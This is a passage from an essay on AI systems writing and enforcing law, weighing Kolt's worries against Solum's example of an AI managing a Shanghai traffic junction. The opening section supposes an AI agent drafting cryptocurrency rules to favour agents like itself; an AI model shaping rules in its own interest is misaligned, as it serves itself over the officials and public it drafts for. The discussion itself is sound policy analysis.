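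### Laws that AI systems write

AI systems may influence the law even if they have no rights, because officials ask them to draft it. An agent that drafted rules on cryptocurrency could make them lenient towards trading by agents like itself. Developers have already involved models in writing the models' own rules. Anthropic, for example, credits several Claude models with helping to write Claude's constitution. Kolt also worries that a few companies' models would do most of the drafting. If the same model helped to draft a statute and later advised the judge who interpreted it, the judge might repeat any mistake it made in the draft.

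The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that rules can work as law only if they are, among other things, public, reasonably stable, intelligible and possible to obey. Kolt explains how AI-made law could fail each of these requirements. A system could change rules faster than people could learn them, or adjust them continuously so that no settled public rule existed. It could write judgments whose reasoning nobody could follow. It could demand precautions against more risks than any person could monitor.

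Solum's best-known example illustrates the case for AI-made law. He imagines a road junction in Shanghai so complicated that drivers can spend days in its traffic jams. The city hands control to an AI system that writes and announces the traffic rules, punishes offenders and revises the rules in response to their effects. The fine for ignoring an ordinary stop sign is 2,000 yuan, rising to 10,000 yuan if the sign is flashing, spinning and changing colour. The system invents words for new offences and explains them in entertaining videos. Within two years the traffic flows smoothly.

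Solum compares the system with human regulators instead of an ideal legislature. Elected politicians already delegate rule-making to unelected specialists, and could delegate it to an AI system in the same way. People might be unable to see how the system arrived at a rule, but they often cannot see what happens in private political negotiations either. He insists that the rules themselves must be public, and suggests designing the system to produce rules that the people who must obey them can understand.

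AI could meet some of Fuller's requirements better than people do, as Kolt acknowledges for consistency. A system could read every regulation in force and find conflicts, such as a security rule that requires a door to stay locked and a fire rule that requires the same door to stay open. It could also rewrite the rules in plain language and tell a shopkeeper which ones apply to her.

A legislature could make Fuller's requirements conditions of the system's authority. It might let the system create new traffic offences only on the first day of each month, and only after 95% of a sample of drivers had correctly explained them. The system could still change lights and lanes from minute to minute, because the rule that drivers must obey the signals would stay the same. Drivers would then know the law, though traffic might flow a little less smoothly.

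Enforcement needs limits too. People can live with many minor rules because officials notice only some offences. Kolt fears that if AI systems detected every offence, people could no longer resist unjust laws through civil disobedience, and those who challenged a law might face punishment before a court heard their case.

Solum does not claim to have proved that governments should use such systems, and he expects more resistance where rules create clear losers, as in climate policy or prisons. A court may also struggle to review a rule that is easy to obey. Suppose the Shanghai system bans left turns from one street on Tuesdays, and nobody knows why. Drivers can follow the ban, and an experiment can confirm that it reduces delays. But if an ambulance driver breaks it and appeals the fine, the judge needs to know whether the ban protects pedestrians or only saves commuters a minute.
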